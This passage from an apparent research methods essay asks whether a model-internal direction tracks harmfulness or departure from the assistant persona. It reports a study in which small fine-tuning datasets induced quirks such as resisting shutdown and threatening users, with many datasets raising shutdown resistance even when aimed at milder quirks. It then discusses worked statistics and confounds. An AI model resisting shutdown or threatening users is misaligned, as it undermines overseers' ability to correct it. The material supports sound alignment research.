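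Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, provide many more harmful and harmless quirks. They built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but give a model one of eight unexpected behaviors. Four of the behaviors are safety problems, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. The others are a 19th-century persona, acting distressed and two odd preferences. Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers, and the team used the same fine-tuning recipe for all of them, so the harmful and harmless quirks are unusually well matched. The team searched for the datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them also worked in all five other models they tried.

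The datasets also changed behaviors they weren't aimed at. Ye and colleagues chose 64 datasets for a study with human readers, eight for each behavior, and found that 67% of them, or about 43, made the model resist shutdown more. Only 32 of the 64 were aimed at safety problems, so at least 11 datasets aimed at the milder quirks must also have increased resistance to shutdown.

Ye and colleagues believe this happens because fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answers with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. The model may have lost a habit without taking on a worse character, so the result doesn't prove that any departure from the assistant persona leads to misalignment. They didn't measure projections, so we can't yet use their data to decide between the two readings. A researcher who uses the collection should test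 each fine-tuned model on all eight behaviors. They should also retrain a few, because some datasets didn't produce their side effect a second time.

### Scoring the four cells

Once the answers have labels, the analysis takes only a few subtractions. Let $m_{00}$ be the mean projection of default answers, $m_{10}$ the mean for harmful answers in character, $m_{01}$ the mean for harmless answers out of character, and $m_{11}$ the mean for answers that are both harmful and out of character. Suppose a direction gives these invented means, measured from the default:

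| | In character | Out of character |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Harmful** | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The harm effect is the average change when an answer becomes harmful and its character stays the same:

$$\frac{(m_{10} - m_{00}) + (m_{11} - m_{01})}{2} = \frac{2.0 + 2.1}{2} = 2.05.$$

The departure effect is the average change when an answer goes out of character and its harmfulness stays the same:

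$$\frac{(m_{01} - m_{00}) + (m_{11} - m_{10})}{2} = \frac{0.5 + 0.6}{2} = 0.55.$$

The interaction shows whether harm matters more when the speaker is out of character:

$$(m_{11} - m_{01}) - (m_{10} - m_{00}) = 2.1 - 2.0 = 0.1.$$

This direction mostly tracks harm, with a smaller contribution from departure. Other invented means show what each interpretation needs:

| What the direction tracks | $m_{00}$ | $m_{10}$ | $m_{01}$ | $m_{11}$ | Harm effect | Departure effect | Interaction |
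|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badness only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, separately | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Villains only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows have the same harm and departure effects and differ only in the interaction. A direction that responds only to villains fits neither reading, although it would pass the usual comparison between ordinary and villainous answers.

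The interaction is also the hardest of the three to measure. Suppose projections within each cell have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each cell has 100 independent answers. The standard error is then 0.15 for the harm and departure effects and 0.30 for the interaction. In the worked example, the departure effect of 0.55 is clearly above zero, but the interaction of 0.1 could easily be noise. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the real standard errors are larger, and researchers should estimate them by resampling whole questions.

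The relative size of the two effects depends on which answers the researcher chose. If the harmful answers give lethal advice and the harmless character is only a mildly theatrical librarian, almost any direction will look like a measure of harm. A better design includes several degrees of harm and characters at several distances from the assistant, so that the researcher can check whether the projection rises with each. Results for individual characters also matter, because the distance version of the departure reading predicts high projections for some harmless characters and low ones for others, and an average could hide this difference.

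### How tone, judges and incoherence could mislead

A direction that responds only to a hostile tone could produce exactly the same means as the worked example, even though those means seem to be good evidence for the good-versus-bad reading. Suppose hostility adds 4 to the projection and nothing else affects it. If 50% of the harmful in-character answers are hostile, along with 12.5% of the harmless out-of-character answers, 65% of the harmful out-of-character answers and none of the default answers, the means are 2.0, 0.5, 2.6 and 0. To rule this out, the test set needs polite villains and a rude assistant that gives sound advice. If the rude assistant's projection is as high as the polite villains', tone is a likely explanation.

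A biased judge can also create a false harm effect by putting answers in the wrong cell. Hunter's judge gave low alignment scores to profane answers that Hunter considered harmless. Hunter switched to another judge model and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Suppose a direction tracks only departure, and half the out-of-character answers are mild and project at 1, while the other half are extreme and project at 3. Harmless and harmful answers are equally common and both average 2, so the true harm effect among them is zero. If the judge labels every extreme harmless answer as harmful, the harmless average falls to 1 and the harmful average rises to about 2.33, creating a gap of about 1.33 that has nothing to do with harm. Human readers should check a sample from every cell, and look most carefully at the answers that moved the averages most.

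Incoherence can instead create a false departure effect. If garbled text has a projection of 3 and a sixth of the pirate's answers are garbled, those answers alone account for the 0.5 in the worked example. Hunter's profane model became less coherent, as many fine-tuned and steered models do. Removing incoherent answers helps, but a judge may also mark dialect or verse as incoherent. The filter would then remove answers from the characters furthest from the assistant and understate the departure effect. Scrambled ordinary assistant answers are a useful control because they show how far incoherence moves the projection without harm or another character.
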